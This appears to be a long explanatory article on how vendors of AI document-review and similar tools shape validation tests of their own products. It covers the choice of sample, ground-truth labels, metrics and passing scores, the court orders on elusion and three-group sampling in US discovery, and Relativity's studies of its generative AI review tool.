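# When AI vendors write the tests that approve their own products

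## How the author of a test can shape its result

Organisations that buy or approve AI products seldom run their own tests. A judge deciding whether a company searched its files properly, or a hospital choosing software to warn of sepsis, usually looks at someone else's test results. Those results often come from the vendor, the company that builds or sells the product, and often the vendor also wrote the rules of the test, helped to write them or paid the people who did. Developers of the largest AI models publish scores and risk evaluations of their own systems. In Europe, companies sit on the committees that draft technical standards for what they sell.

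Whoever writes a test can influence its result without falsifying a figure. A test involves many decisions that affect the score, and most of them have more than one defensible answer.

A validation protocol is the written set of rules for such a test. It specifies which items the test includes (the sample), which labels count as correct (the ground truth), what number the testers calculate (the measure), what value is good enough (the passing score) and what outsiders get to see (the disclosure).

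Lawyers have argued about these five choices for over a decade. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and when there are millions of emails, software does much of the sorting. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) offers a model protocol for checking the outcome. The sample consists of 400 documents that the review marked as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded before any human saw them. If a keyword search had removed documents before that, the sample includes 1,600 of those too. A lawyer familiar with the case labels all the sampled documents in random order, without knowing which group each came from, and those labels are the ground truth. The measure is the share of relevant documents that the whole process found. The two sides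 then meet to discuss whether the review missed anything substantial, rather than applying a fixed passing score. The opponent receives the estimate of that share and a table of every sampled document with its label.

Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist, also have a stake in the result. In a draft of the chapter, they disclose that they own the trademark on "Continuous Active Learning", the method they rate most highly.

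### One tool, several scores

Suppose a tool has to find 500 items among 10,000. The prevalence, or the share of items the tool should find, is 5%. The tool flags 600 items, and 400 of those flags are right. Its recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of the 500 items that it found, 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its precision is the share of its flags that were right, 400 out of 600, or 67%.

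Suppose a tool finds 400 of the 500 items it should find, a recall of 80%. The vendor then writes a test protocol that excludes 80 hard cases, all of which the tool missed. Perhaps they are scanned pages with poor print, and the vendor reasons that nobody would use the tool on those. The tool still finds 400 items, but now out of 420, so its recall rises to 95% even though the tool hasn't changed.

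Labels can have a similar effect. Suppose the person labeling the items can see what the tool flagged and gives it the benefit of the doubt on 60 of its 200 false alarms. Those 60 then count as correct finds, and both figures go up.

| Protocol | Items to find | Found | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, independent labels | 500 | 400 | 600 | 80% | 67% |
| 80 missed cases left out | 420 | 400 | 600 | 95% | 67% |
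| 60 false alarms relabelled as correct | 560 | 460 | 600 | 82% | 77% |
| Both changes | 480 | 460 | 600 | 96% | 77% |

The choice of measure can hide more than either of these changes. Accuracy, the share of all items that the tool sorted correctly, is 97% in the first row, but a tool that flags nothing would score 95%. Grossman and Cormack similarly warn that when 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, a review that finds none of them is 99% accurate. They criticize the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that is relevant, almost as strongly when lawyers quote it alone.

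Most tools give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a vendor that reports only recall can get almost any figure it likes. In an antitrust case against US airlines, one defendant's production had 97% recall but 17% precision. About 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it produced were relevant.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures a model's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the model ranks the true case higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital has to run its software at a particular threshold, and AUC does not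 measure how many patients the software will miss there or how many false alarms the staff will have to answer.

Sample size also matters, and the sample must be larger when prevalence is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, explains that estimating recall within five percentage points takes 385 *relevant* documents, not 385 documents in total, as lawyers often say. At a prevalence of 5%, that means drawing about 7,700 documents. At 2%, a random sample of 1,000 contains about twenty relevant documents, and if the tool found sixteen of them, its true recall could be anywhere from the high 50s to the low 90s in percentage terms. If a protocol prescribes a small sample and leaves out the margin of error, a mediocre tool can look good by luck.

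Many lawyers treat 70% or 75% recall as the passing score. Grossman and Cormack think this tradition rests on a misreading. Studies of relevance judgements show that when two equally competent teams label the same documents, each team agrees with at most about 70% of what the other called relevant. So 70% is roughly the best that a single careful human review can score when somebody else supplies the ground truth. Any review scores 100% against its own labels. If someone flips 30% of the relevant labels in a set to "not relevant", the altered set still has 70% recall against the original, but it would have at most 49% against independent labels.

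Ahmadia and colleagues also reject a fixed target, but their reason is that a patent fight over core technical documents may deserve a higher one than a routine employment dispute. They want the legal team to settle the criteria and write them down before the review begins. That timing seems to matter more than the number, because someone who picks the passing score after seeing the result can set it low enough for any result to pass.

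An outsider can correct for these choices only if they are disclosed. A reader who knows about the 80 excluded cases can quickly put them back and recompute the recall, which is impossible from the "95%" figure alone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says there is "no set standard" in US litigation for how much a party must reveal about its review software.

### Five jobs

Testing a product involves writing the test, choosing the data, running the test, paying for it and deciding what passes. One party can do all of this, or as many as five can share it, so asking whether a vendor "tested its own product" is too crude.

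Each job influences the result in a different way. In the example above, whoever wrote the protocol raised the result from 80% to 95% by excluding the poor scans, though whoever chose the data could have had the same effect by never collecting them. Whoever ran the test relabelled the false alarms. Whoever pays for a test doesn't change the numbers directly, but can often choose the tester and may control whether the result is published.

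From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public exercise in document review, the Legal Track of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The organisers supplied a common set of documents and mock requests, volunteers did much of the work of building the ground truth, and companies and universities ran their own software on it all. Vendors therefore operated the tools but did not pick the documents or decide which answers were right. Two methods did much better than manual review, while the majority did worse. By Grossman and Cormack's account, a great many vendors then relabelled their existing search software as "technology-assisted review" and cited the good results as evidence for it, in effect choosing their data after the fact.

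### Certificates and acceptance

Standards bodies use "certification" narrowly. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, follows the standard ISO/IEC 17000 in defining it as a "third-party attestation" about a product, process, system or person. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, a third party must be independent of both the provider and anyone with a user's interest in the product. When a provider vouches for its own product, the proper term is "declaration". Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000, notes that there is no corresponding term for attestation by a second party, such as a customer, and that an attestation does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

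By that vocabulary, a law firm that validates a review tool it has bought is not certifying anything, and neither is a hospital that tries out a vendor's model on its own wards. Often nobody issues a certificate, and a court, an examining body, a hospital or the AI developer itself accepts the evidence as good enough to go ahead. This acceptance can be narrower than it looks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* in June 2026, a US court accepted a review done with a generative AI tool. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributed the review's defensibility to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, and not to the tool itself.

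Grossman and Cormack wrote that, in a perfect world, a recognised body would set standards for review technology and certify particular tools and protocols, but no organisation had taken this on. The sentence was in their June 2020 draft and remained in the January 2021 version.

There still appears to be no standard for measuring the effectiveness of review tools. The nearest candidate is ISO/IEC 27050, a four-part international standard on electronic discovery, completed in April 2021. Grossman and Cormack had already noted that the series did not cover how to measure effectiveness, and the finished text does not seem to have changed that. *ISO Publishes the Electronic Discovery Standard* (Teppler and Hibbard, 2022) reprints the requirements for handing over documents, which call for "appropriate methods and metrics" without naming a metric or a score. Hibbard was the standard's project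 editor. The final draft of Part 4 (ISO, 2021) has one short subclause on technology-assisted review and no heading on measuring how well it works. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition of Part 1 without change in 2025, and in July 2026 the 2021 edition of Part 4 was still current, though under review.

Practitioners have also written guidance. More than 25 volunteers began work in 2016 on EDRM's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), a joint project with Duke Law School. But the guidelines set no "bright-line rules" for what counts as a reasonable review, as Moreland (2019) reported in *EDRM's TAR Guidelines*. Generative AI has widened this gap in standards. Cameron (2026) complained in March, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, that nothing like the TREC exercise exists for the new tools. Cameron also relayed Grossman's view that the profession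 had deployed them without independent validation first. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* listed clearer standards and shared benchmarks among the things still missing in early 2026.

Ahmadia and colleagues observe that courts have given limited guidance on how to measure success, and they offer a framework to fill the gap. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, the vendor whose tool was at issue in *Schulte*.

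### Why vendors write the tests

That article is also a decent argument for letting vendors write the tests. It uses its authors' knowledge of statistics against practices that make software like their employer's look better than it is. In one worked example, recall is just 55% even though only 5% of the documents in the discard pile are relevant. Few judges, and probably few buyers, would have worked that out for themselves. The people who built a tool also tend to know where it fails, and a test by someone who doesn't know may miss the worst failures.

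An outside tester also needs permission, contracts and secure systems before getting access to anything. Documents in a lawsuit are confidential, and some are privileged. Patient records are private, and an unreleased AI model is stored on its developer's own computers.

Independent ground truth is also slow and costly to produce. For a later TREC exercise in 2016, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling one collection of emails for 34 topics. A vendor that updates its product every few months cannot wait for such labelling each time, and its customers may not want to either.

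The strongest argument for vendor-written tests is that nobody else may be willing to do the testing. Grossman and Cormack called for a consortium of vendors, regulators or practitioners to do it. Jason Baron, a lawyer who helped found the TREC Legal Track, had already argued for a federal benchmarking standard in 2005. A vendor's test is better than no test, provided that people read it as a vendor's test.

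Product law also accepts self-testing, within limits. Manufacturers must show that a product meets legal requirements before sale, a procedure called conformity assessment. According to a European Commission paper on the procedure, a manufacturer's own statement and technical examinations may be enough for products of low risk and complexity. The manufacturer then has to carry out every check that an outside body would. It is unclear how many AI products are low in both risk and complexity.

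### Interest without dishonesty

People misjudge their own searches even when they have nothing to gain by it. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, and they couldn't see the ones they had missed. A vendor that mostly looks at its tool's successes is in much the same position.

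Knowing the tool's answer also biases reviewers' judgement. Grossman and Cormack call it well established that reviewers are influenced by knowing which pile a document came from, "regardless of the motivation of the reviewer", and even by the order in which documents appear. The six studies they cite concern cues and order, not money, so they do not show that a financial stake makes the bias worse, though it seems unlikely to reduce it. Hiding which pile each document came from removes that cue, whoever pays the reviewer.

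A vendor can also shape a test's result without being biased. It naturally measures the part of the process that it sells. If the software finds 85% of the relevant documents and the human reviewers then recognise 85% of those, the whole process has found 72%. If a keyword search that keeps 85% of the relevant documents runs first, the figure drops to 61%. Reporting "85% recall" is therefore accurate for the software but misleading about what the other side receives. Most vendors of review software also demonstrate it on some version of the emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and good results on those familiar emails may be a poor guide to how the software will perform on a buyer's own files.

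A vendor can also carefully measure the wrong task. Cameron objects that recall and precision measure only whether generative AI software selected the right documents, while lawyers now also rely on its summaries and its reasons for calling a document privileged.

European product rules treat the problem as more about organisation than character. According to the Commission's paper, a manufacturer may have its own accredited assessment body, but that body must only carry out assessments and be independent of the units that design, make and sell the product.

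## Predictive coding in lawsuits: testing only the discarded documents

US lawsuits do not separate the tester from the tested in this way. In discovery, when the sides exchange documents before trial, the side that holds the documents (the producing party) searches its own files, chooses the software and usually tests the result. One of its lawyers then signs the response. By signing, the lawyer certifies a "reasonable inquiry" under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, not that the search found everything. The rule does not specify a test.

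In technology-assisted review (TAR), first called predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not relevant, and software learns from the labels to score the rest. The parties' *Joint Progress Report* (2026) in the Zelis antitrust litigation (No. 1:25-cv-10734, District of Massachusetts) includes an agreed protocol that covers both main versions of TAR. In the older version, an expert labels 2,000 random documents used only to test the software, and at least 1,750 others to start the training. Training continues in rounds until the producing party concludes that recall has reached 70% and precision at least 60%.

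The newer version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. Reviewers label a first set of documents, and the software scores the whole collection and moves the highest-scoring documents to the front of the queue. After reviewers label each batch, the software learns from the new labels and rescores the remaining documents. Early batches consist mostly of relevant documents, and later ones contain fewer and fewer. Under the Zelis protocol, reviewers may not stop until the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, are no more than 10% to 15% relevant.

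By then the collection has three parts: documents that reviewers read and marked relevant, documents they read and rejected, and documents nobody read because the software ranked them too low. The last two make up the discard pile, but lawyers who "test the discards" usually sample only the unread documents.

### The first approval

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, appears to have issued the first court approval of predictive coding. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (No. 11 Civ. 1279), Peck (2012) let the public relations firm MSL use it on about three million emails. Five women had sued MSL and its parent company for sex discrimination. Both sides accepted the technique in principle but disagreed about how to use it.

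MSL's lawyers were to train the software in seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected, to check for highly relevant ones. That sample size gives a margin of error of two percentage points. The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant documents in the sample would be too many. Peck called the complaint premature, since one "smoking gun" might matter more than several documents that repeat what is already known. His point is fair, but his decision left the passing score open until the result was in. If the software rejected nearly three million emails and 1% of them were relevant, MSL would leave out almost 30,000 relevant emails.

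The evidence for the method came largely from people who sold or studied it. Each side's vendors served as its experts and addressed the court without taking an oath, and Peck found their presence very helpful. He cited two studies, including Grossman and Cormack's 2011 analysis of the TREC results. He also held that the *Daubert* standard, which US courts use to keep unreliable expert evidence from juries, does not apply to search methods in discovery. MSL therefore never had to show a known error rate, which it might have had to do for scientific evidence at trial. Peck wrote that he was not endorsing any vendor and kept vendors' names out of the body of the opinion, but the attached protocol identifies MSL's software as Recommind's Axcelerate.

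MSL's openness made approval easier. It promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read in the training rounds and in the final sample, including the irrelevant ones. This let the plaintiffs dispute the labels.

Before the case reached him, Peck had argued for the technique in an October 2011 article, which he later quoted at length in the opinion. In it, he told lawyers waiting for a ruling to take the article itself as "a sign of judicial approval". The plaintiffs later asked him to withdraw from the case, pointing to his public advocacy and his conference appearances with Ralph Losey, one of MSL's lawyers, whom the opinion also cites. Peck refused in June 2012, and the district judge upheld the refusal. Advocating a technique is different from having a financial stake in it, but few people in 2012 knew enough to judge such software, and many of them knew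 each other.

### Recall from an elusion sample

A producing party knows how many documents its reviewers marked relevant, but to calculate recall it must also estimate how many they missed. It can draw a random sample of the unread documents (an elusion sample) and apply the share of relevant ones to the whole unread group:

recall ≈ R ÷ (R + e × U)

Here R is the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant, U is the number that nobody read, and e is the elusion rate in the sample. The formula assumes that the reviewers made no errors, since it counts every document in R as truly relevant and has no term for relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected.

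In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant at the e-discovery company ILS, works through a hypothetical collection of five million documents. ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, published the piece.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
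| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Based on the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Based on all three samples, the collection holds about 605,000 relevant documents, and the review found 225,000 of them, so recall is 37%.

In general terms, if p is the share of R that is truly relevant, H is the number of documents that reviewers rejected and m is the share of those that were relevant after all, then

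recall ≈ p × R ÷ (p × R + m × H + e × U)

The shorter formula is the special case in which the reviewers made no mistakes, so p is 1 and m is 0. Nearly all of the drop in Forrest's example comes from m, because correcting only for the documents wrongly marked relevant would lower the estimate from 76% to 74%.

A margin of error does not reveal this problem, because it accounts for chance in sampling but not for wrong labels. The elusion sample in the example supports a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 82%, well above 37%.

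However, Forrest's reviewers are unusually bad, and 40% of their rejections were wrong. If only 4% were wrong, the three samples would give a recall of 67%, which is nine points below the elusion estimate rather than 39 points. The size of this gap depends on the reviewers' error rate, which an elusion sample doesn't measure.

### All three groups

A court order had described the fuller test years earlier. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) set the search rules for *In re Broiler Chicken* (No. 1:16-cv-08637, Northern District of Illinois), a large antitrust case over the US chicken market. Jeffrey Gilbert was the magistrate judge, but Maura Grossman, the special master appointed to help settle technical disputes, wrote the order.

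It requires the producing party to draw 500 random documents from those its review marked relevant, 500 from those a human rejected and 2,000 from those nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, and the party scales each sample up as in the table above. Its opponent receives the estimate, a list of the 3,000 documents with their groups and labels, and copies of any relevant, non-privileged ones it did not already have. A party that reviews everything by hand must run a similar test on 500 documents it marked relevant and 2,500 it rejected.

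Gilbert and Grossman set no passing score. A recall of 70% to 80% is "consistent with" an adequate review, but the parties must also look at what the missed documents contain. If too many of them are new and important, the review continues.

Labelling all three groups blind also makes the test harder to skew. Suppose the lawyer who labels the sample accepts only half of the relevant documents, whichever group they come from. In Forrest's example, the recall estimate from the elusion test would rise from 76% to 86%, because only the count of missed documents would fall. The three-group estimate would stay at 37%, because the counts of found and missed documents would both halve.

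The test still has two weaknesses. The lawyer who decides what is relevant works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review, and the opponent doesn't see the sampled documents this lawyer calls irrelevant. The test also begins after any keyword search. The order treats the collection as complete at that point, so relevant documents that the keywords removed don't lower the score.

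### Measurements in an Irish case

The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from a lawsuit of about $1 billion in Ireland, in which the administrators of a collapsed insurance company sued its former auditors and had to search more than 300 million documents. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe the labelling in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. Experienced barristers worked in pairs on ten broad topics, and each pair labelled some documents in common. Agreement within pairs ranged from 97% on one topic down to 56% in one of the reviews. In a group of four, one reviewer still marked 86% of a batch relevant five batches after the last of the other three had dropped to 3%. The barristers were qualified and paid commercial rates, but the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes clearly failed for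 them.

Harbison and colleagues found recall estimates from elusion samples, which are drawn only from the discarded documents, "highly unreliable". They blame incentives as well as error. When reviewers know that the whole sample came from the discards and that each relevant document will lower the score, they tend to apply a stricter standard than in the main review, perhaps without noticing. Tests that sampled all the groups were "still flawed" but considerably more reliable.

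O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and two colleagues measured the difference in 2024, using 169,000 documents from the same collection. Forrest's article for ACEDS lists five pairs of recall figures from their comparison, with elusion sampling first and the fuller test second: 94% and 65%, 89% and 69%, 91% and 55%, 67% and 42%, and 40% and 24%. In three of the five, the review would have met a 70% target on the elusion figure but missed it on the other. Forrest picked these examples to make a point, so the typical gap may be smaller, though a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a gap of similar size, 100% against 64%.

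The people who measured the gap had something to gain from it. Grossman and Cormack hold a trademark and US patents on active-learning methods for classifying documents. In the Irish tests, which had a budget of about €3 million, the team compared its own tools with a leading commercial product to make its tools acceptable to an Irish court, and concluded that they did significantly better. The elusion-based figures came from a rival platform, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand more testing from defendants. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check, but someone without a competing product should repeat the measurements.

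Even the lower figures are not exact measures of completeness. According to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), a short paper from the same litigation, recall estimates in general are valid only when they rest on independent labels, and useful only for comparing one method with another. Lawyers seldom use independent labels or limit themselves to such comparisons.

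### Uber and Insulin Pricing

The three-group test then came up in two large cases. The first is the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers (No. 3:23-md-03084, Northern District of California), in which Grossman was Uber's expert and Forrest the plaintiffs'. Forrest writes that the court rejected Uber's proposal to use only an elusion sample and, in a May 2024 protocol, required samples of the *Broiler Chicken* sizes. (His footnote gives that protocol the case number of the insulin litigation.) But in *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), issued that March, the court resolved a different dispute. By then, Uber's own draft counted sampled documents from all three groups.

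The plaintiffs did win the right to have their reviewers label the non-privileged documents in the sample, including those Uber considered irrelevant, without knowing Uber's labels, and to bring any disagreement to the judge. The court also told the parties to work out a test of "end-to-end recall", which counts relevant documents lost to keyword searches. Both rulings address weaknesses of the 2018 order. Uber had objected that the plaintiffs' plan gave them too much insight into its search and that an 80% benchmark was unrealistic. The court kept 80% as a trigger for discussion, but added that even recall below 70% would not necessarily make a review inadequate.

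The same court later applied similar scrutiny to the other side. In June 2025 it let Uber audit the relevance decisions that the plaintiffs' lawyers had made about their clients' social media posts (Favro, 2026, *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*).

The ruling on elusion is clearer in the insulin case. In *In re Insulin Pricing* (No. 2:23-md-03080, District of New Jersey), the defendant Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion set that left out documents its lawyers had checked for quality. On 11 April 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh found that this could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered Express Scripts to use the *Broiler Chicken* method, with samples from the full set of documents.

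Express Scripts won several other points, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Singh declined to fix a stopping point in advance, accepted the company's commitment to aim for a recall of 70% or more, and did not yet make it disclose which group each sampled document came from. She was also reluctant to let one side impose its measures on the other, and said she was ruling on a "limited record". Exterro, which sells e-discovery software, nevertheless presents the decision in its *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* as a clear signal that validation must extend beyond a limited subset.

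### How one method became the norm

Lawyers now reuse the three-group test in new cases. The Zelis protocol, which the parties asked the court to adopt in July 2026, uses the same groups as the *Broiler Chicken* order but takes 400 documents instead of 500 from each of the first two. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2025), the insurer Cigna and its opponents in a California case adopted a protocol written for a case in Connecticut. They replaced the references to local court rules and agreed that Cigna could use one validation sample for both lawsuits.

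Professional bodies have also produced a template, the *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023). It comes from The Future Society, a policy institute, and IEEE, an engineers' association, but two people from the industry, Nicolas Economou and Bruce Hedin, conceived it, and Hedin drafted it. Economou had been chief executive of H5, a company that sold document review, and Hedin had been a scientist there. By 2023 Hedin had his own consulting firm. A group of judges, practitioners, consultants and academics reviewed the drafts. The protocol tests keyword searches separately from the review that follows, so it covers a stage that the 2018 order leaves out. In the foreword, the retired magistrate judge John Facciola praises its scientific basis and writes that lawyers now "get to use it and test it".

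The agreement among these courts is weaker evidence than the number of orders suggests, because so much of it goes back to one person. Grossman co-wrote a study that Peck relied on, wrote the *Broiler Chicken* order and advised Uber, and Singh cited her opinion on how to train the software. But she has worked for a producing party as well as for a court, so the method is not simply a plaintiffs' invention. Vendors built elusion tests into their platforms and explained the technology to judges, while the fuller test came from researchers with a competing method.

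### The producing parties' reply

Defendants' lawyers dispute that the rules require any of this. *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery* (Weiner and Backhouse, 2019) points out that the word "transparency" does not appear in the Federal Rules. Weiner and Backhouse both work at Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers. They describe *Broiler Chicken* as a heavily negotiated compromise in a dispute over a market worth more than $30 billion a year, and a poor model for ordinary lawsuits.

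Weiner and Backhouse rely on the sixth of the Sedona Principles, influential guidelines from a group of judges and lawyers, under which the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. It knows its systems, it pays for the search, and it faces penalties if it gets the search wrong. An opponent who doesn't pay may ask for too much, out of ignorance or as a tactic. Arguments about search methods are also expensive, and in one case a judge spent two full days hearing one. Weiner and Backhouse would therefore allow questions about a search only after the opponent has shown a specific defect in what it received. Several courts have taken that view, including one in Utah that refused to order disclosure in 2018 because the plaintiff had no specific examples of missing documents.

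This rule requires the opponent to prove a defect before sampling the rejected documents, but the opponent usually cannot name a document it has never seen. Sampling is one of the few ways to discover a defect, so the rule may protect the worst reviews.

Cost is a stronger argument against lengthy negotiations than against sampling. MSL estimated in 2012 that review cost $5 per document. At that price, a sample of 3,000 documents costs $15,000, while the million documents that reviewers read in Forrest's example cost $5 million. An experienced lawyer costs more than $5 per document, and a failed test means further review, but the sample is still a small part of the bill in a large case. It may be a larger part in a small case, and the *Broiler Chicken* order allows a party to ask for smaller samples if the burden would be disproportionate.

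Some judges have ordered a limited check of the labels instead of full disclosure. In *Winfield v. City of New York* in 2017, the court declined to supervise how the city trained its software, in a passage that Weiner and Backhouse quote with approval, but it ordered the city to hand over a sample of 300 documents. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson followed that example in July 2026 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* (No. 25-cv-03477, Northern District of California), a separate case from the passenger litigation. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the FTC suspected Uber's reviewers of defining relevance too narrowly, because they had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. Uber replied that the percentage was low because the search terms were broad.

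Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% eleven days before Uber's deadline, but ordered Uber to produce 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first training set. Uber had argued that these choices would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that this reasoning would also protect the relevant documents, so no review would ever produce anything. The 300 documents could show whether Uber's reviewers had defined relevance too narrowly. Recall could be high even if they had, because it would be measured using the same definition.

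## Generative AI document review: vendor research and the first court orders

In a generative AI review, lawyers have to define relevance in writing, because the software works from instructions instead of labelled examples. The e-discovery company Relativity makes one such product, aiR for Review. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read each document and decide whether it is relevant.

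### How aiR for Review labels a document

Before a large review, senior lawyers normally write a protocol that tells human reviewers what counts as relevant. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues copied parts of such a protocol into the prompt, or written instructions, for an early version of aiR. They included the definition of relevance, the important names and terms, and the main issues in the case. They left out the sections on privilege and personal data because unnecessary text was likely to make the model's decisions worse.

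For each document, the software sent this prompt and the document's text to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The prompt told the model to quote passages that might make the document relevant, give reasons for and against, and then choose a score. A score of 1 meant not relevant, 2 borderline, 3 relevant and 4 very relevant, while 0 meant there was too little information to decide. The team counted scores of 2 and above as relevant, which favours recall over precision. The model read each document on its own, so it could not use one email to make sense of another.

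In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) write that the current product gives a score, a rationale and a "consideration", which is an argument against the model's own answer. These explanations help a lawyer check a decision quickly. But Ahmadia and colleagues warn that the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer and can make reviewers rely on the model too much.

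Lawyers can also test the tool before paying for a full review. They try a prompt on a few documents, revise it where the model makes mistakes, and then score it on a random sample of about 1,000 documents. If the score is good enough, they run the prompt on the whole collection.

### Relativity's first study

*Beyond the Bar* has eleven authors, of whom seven worked for Relativity and four for a firm called Redgrave Data. They state that the study was part of developing a commercial product. They ran it during a US lawsuit, on a collection of about 134,000 documents, most of which contract lawyers had already reviewed. Senior lawyers on the case then labelled 547 documents to provide the ground truth.

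GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision. The contract lawyers had 55% recall and 91% precision. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model that OpenAI released during the study, had 89% recall and 61% precision.

The senior lawyers could see both the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output when they assigned their labels. Omrani and colleagues disclose this and defend it as the way senior lawyers work, since they settle disagreements and are responsible for the result. That describes legal practice fairly, but labels made with the tool's output in view are a poor independent check on the tool.

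The paper's results depend heavily on a few of these labels. The senior lawyers labelled 90 of the documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had flagged, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 38. Scaled up to the collection, those 38 represent about 23,000 documents, or more than 40% of all the relevant ones. If the senior lawyers had labelled blind and accepted only 19 of the 90, GPT-4's recall would still be about 95%, but its precision would fall from 60% to 47%, and the contract lawyers' recall would rise from 55% to 70%. Nobody knows what a blind test would have shown, and the senior lawyers may also have deferred to the contract lawyers.

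The 96% recall is also less impressive because GPT-4 flagged about 72% of the reviewed documents. Roughly 45% of the reviewed documents were relevant, so a tool that flagged everything would have had 100% recall and 45% precision. Omrani and colleagues call the 96% "arguably overkill" and expected to give up some recall for better precision. They give no margins of error. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the score may not apply to the current product.

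### Relativity's advice on testing

Three people from Relativity, Aron Ahmadia, Nathan Reff and Cristin Traylor, worked on both *Beyond the Bar* and the 2026 law review article. In the article, they and their two co-authors cite the 55% and 96% recall figures as evidence that human reviewers miss many relevant documents. They call the source "one study" and do not mention that its labels were not blind.

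Their advice to others is stricter than their own earlier practice, which suggests that the vendor doesn't only want easy approvals. They recommend a single random sample from the whole collection, including documents the tool flagged and those it rejected. Labellers shouldn't know at first which are which, and the sample must exclude documents the lawyers used to write the prompt. They want a test before the full run and usually another at the end, and they say a new test may be necessary if the prompt, the model or the collection changes. They also warn against treating a 3% elusion rate as 97% recall.

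However, the article recommends that after the blind round, the labellers see where the tool disagreed with them and have the chance to change their labels. In the article's worked example, a sample of 1,600 documents contains 400 relevant ones. The review found 350 of these, missed 50 and wrongly flagged 98 others, so its recall is 87.5% and its precision 78%. Suppose the labellers then decide that 20 of the missed documents were not relevant after all and that 30 of the wrongly flagged ones were relevant. Recall rises to 93% and precision to 85%.

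Some of those changes may be correct. But the labellers reconsider only the documents on which they and the tool disagreed, so every change improves the tool's score. Correcting a mistake they shared with the tool would lower its score, but they never review the documents on which they agreed. Ahmadia and colleagues require a log of the changes, from which an outsider could recover the blind score, but they do not include the log in their list of what to disclose.

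Although they call for written criteria, they also think it "may be prudent" not to commit to specific numbers for the passing score. The parties may agree to accept a disappointing result if further work would cost too much. Some flexibility makes sense because document collections are unpredictable, but it also lets a producing party argue for a lower standard once it knows its score.

### The Redgrave comparison

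A better-designed test of aiR appeared in June 2026. Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A lawyer used aiR for one, and a team of 24 people used Relativity's older active-learning software for the other. Relevance was difficult to judge because a document had to contain evidence of complying with, violating, or recklessly disregarding federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

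Keeling, in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's own blog, reports these results:

| | aiR for Review | Human team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

One expert established the ground truth by labelling a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's scores or reasons. Keeling confirms that the figures for both reviews are based on these labels. The study therefore avoids the main weakness of *Beyond the Bar*.

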